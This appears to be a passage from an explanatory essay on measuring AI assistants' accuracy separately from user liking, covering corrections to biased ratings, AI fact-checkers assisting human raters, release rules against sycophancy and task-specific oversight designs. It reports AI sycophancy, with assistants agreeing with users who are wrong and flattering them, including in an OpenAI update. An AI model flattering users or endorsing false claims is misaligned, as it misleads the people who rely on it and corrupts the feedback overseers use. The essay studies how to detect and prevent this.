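User ratings are more useful when users make fewer mistakes. If users' only mistake were approving wrong answers, about 440 audits per model would be enough even at λ = 1. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI judges. Adding their predictions of workers' ratings to a small sample of real ratings typically did not make the estimates more precise.

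Auditing one model and applying the result to all the others would be cheaper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that a company could use for this:

true accuracy = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that raters call correct, q1 is how often they approve a right answer and q0 is how often they reject a wrong one. If users approve 95 per cent of right answers and reject 25 per cent of wrong ones, the formula gives 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 75 per cent, for model A and 0.09 ÷ 0.20, or 45 per cent, for model B.

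Model A is still ahead. As long as users approve right answers more often than wrong ones, a higher p gives a higher result, so a formula with the same q0 and q1 for both models can never reverse their order. Using the same values assumes that users spot errors equally well in every model, but a charming model's errors may be harder to spot. Each model and each major update therefore needs its own audit.

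The formula is also unreliable when users can't check answers. It divides by the difference between how often users approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones, which is small when answers are hard to check. If the difference is 0.2, any error in p becomes five times larger. When *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the formula to AI judges, 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100 per cent.

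According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, expert checks are a poor way to monitor people who rate by preference, because raters can legitimately disagree when there is no right answer. An expert's different preference doesn't show that a rater was careless. Experts can also be swayed by a confident tone, so it would help to show them only the claims in an answer.

Corrected percentages can rank models, but they don't identify which answers to reward in training. For training, the company could use the audited answers themselves, or penalise agreement with claims that its experts have found to be false.

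### Automatic checks and AI critics

A company hardly needs raters to judge accuracy when a program can test the answer. The program can run code, redo a sum or confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page. These checks cost little to run once built, but code may pass every test and still have a security hole, and a genuine quotation may come from a page that is wrong.

For most other answers, an AI model can help people look for errors. Jain and colleagues built a checker that searched the web, quoted what it found, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini, the checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while people were right 71.3 per cent of the time.

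The researchers therefore gave people those 280 and let the checker decide the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when people could also see the checker's search results and quotations.

When the checker's verdict would have been right, showing people only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict would have been wrong, this evidence did not mislead people, whose accuracy was 64.0 per cent with it and 61.5 per cent without it. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent when the checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

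The benefit also faded as raters got better at the job. In a later round, individual unassisted raters were right 82.7 per cent of the time on the full set, up from 75.1 per cent. By then the evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and showing raters the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy. A company would have to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

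The newest large study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same danger. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people without AI help answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly. Some of their mistakes were on different questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0 per cent.

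People lost most of this advantage when they used the help that the researchers tested. One method showed people the AI's three best answers, each with a short reason. On questions that the AI got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. A method that split each question into smaller ones, with many of the answers already filled in, had a similar effect. The researchers did not assign people to the methods at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

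Overall accuracy changed little, at 61.7 per cent with the first method and 64.5 per cent with the second, because people copied more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. A company that looked only at the average would miss the increase in copied errors. Raters are most useful when they catch what the AI missed. If they repeat its errors instead, training will reward errors that a human appears to have approved.

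Another idea is to show people arguments for both answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions on subjects such as medicine and contract law, along with an AI model that answered about three quarters of them correctly. People who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but no better overall. Jain and colleagues found that opposing arguments made no detectable difference, whether the model was right or wrong. The evidence is stronger for showing quotations without a verdict, which suits factual claims with reliable sources.

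### Rules that block a release

All these measures are useless if a company still releases whichever version users rate highest. Under a release rule, the company sets a test and a pass mark in advance and does not release a version that fails, however much users like it.

Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI later promised to let testers' impressions block a launch, but this is not evidence that such a rule works under commercial pressure.

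A good test checks whether the assistant agrees with users who are wrong and whether it contradicts users who are right. The company might ask about the ISA allowance with no figure, with the false £25,000 and with the correct £20,000. The assistant should correct the false figure and confirm the true one. Without the version that includes the correct figure, an assistant that contradicted every user would pass.

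The pass mark shouldn't depend only on the previous model's score. On a test of opinions, Naveed and Fain's assistant agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time with no special instructions, and 54.8 per cent when they told it to put accuracy first. A rule that new versions be no more sycophantic than old ones would allow the next version to keep agreeing 71.7 per cent of the time. The test also has to be large, because detecting a rise in failures from 5 to 8 per cent takes about 1,050 questions per version.

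A company should test the final combination of changes, because OpenAI had tested several changes separately and each had looked beneficial. It should test again whenever it edits the assistant's standing instructions, since OpenAI could reduce the flattery by editing them, without retraining the model. It should also test the product people actually use, because sycophancy can depend on how people reach the model, as the title of *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* states.

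Developers may learn to pass a fixed test without improving anything else, so some questions should stay secret and change often. The rule's main drawback is commercial, because if it ever changes a decision, the company will have to give up a version that its users prefer.

### Why liking needs its own score

Asking users what they like is still useful, because an accurate answer helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Users trusted Naveed and Fain's most accurate persona less than the same model without instructions. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which warmth nudged people who were very unsure to accept an AI's answers. That benefits them when the answer is right, but it also makes wrong answers more dangerous.

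Suppose a blunt assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and its users follow 60 per cent of its advice, while a pleasant one is right 80 per cent of the time and its users follow 90 per cent. Suppose also that both groups of users follow right and wrong advice equally often.

| Per 100 answers | Blunt assistant | Pleasant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right and followed | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong and followed | 6 | 18 |
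| Net benefit if an error costs as much as a right answer gains | 48 | 54 |
| Net benefit if an error costs twice as much | 42 | 36 |

The pleasant assistant does more good when errors do little harm, as with recipes, and the blunt one when they do serious harm, as with tax. These numbers are invented, and they leave out users who quit the blunt assistant. The best choice would be an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time and pleasant enough that people follow its advice, and a developer would have to measure both qualities to look for one.

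Adding the two scores would bring back the original problem, because enough charm could make up for any number of errors. The developer could instead set a minimum for audited accuracy and choose the best-liked version that meets it. This is close to Steve Kaplan's advice on hiring chief executives.

### Which design suits which task

Separate questions and release rules make sense for every task. The choice among the other designs depends mainly on who can find out that an answer was wrong, and when.

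| Task | Where to get the verdict on accuracy | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code and sums | Automatic tests, then a later rating from the user | Security holes, rare cases and the wrong formula |
| Recipes, shopping and travel | A rating after the meal, purchase or trip | Users who didn't follow the advice or don't reply |
| Facts with good sources | Paid raters who see quotations but no AI verdict | Sources that repeat the same error |
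| Tax, law and medicine | Experts' audits of each model | Errors that experts share, and small differences between models |
| Feedback on the user's own work | Outsiders who don't know which model gave it | What the user was trying to achieve |
| Quarrels and personal decisions | Outsiders, then a later rating from the user | The other person's side of the story |
| Company and comfort | Mostly the liking score, with later questions about the user's life | Harm that the user doesn't connect with the assistant |
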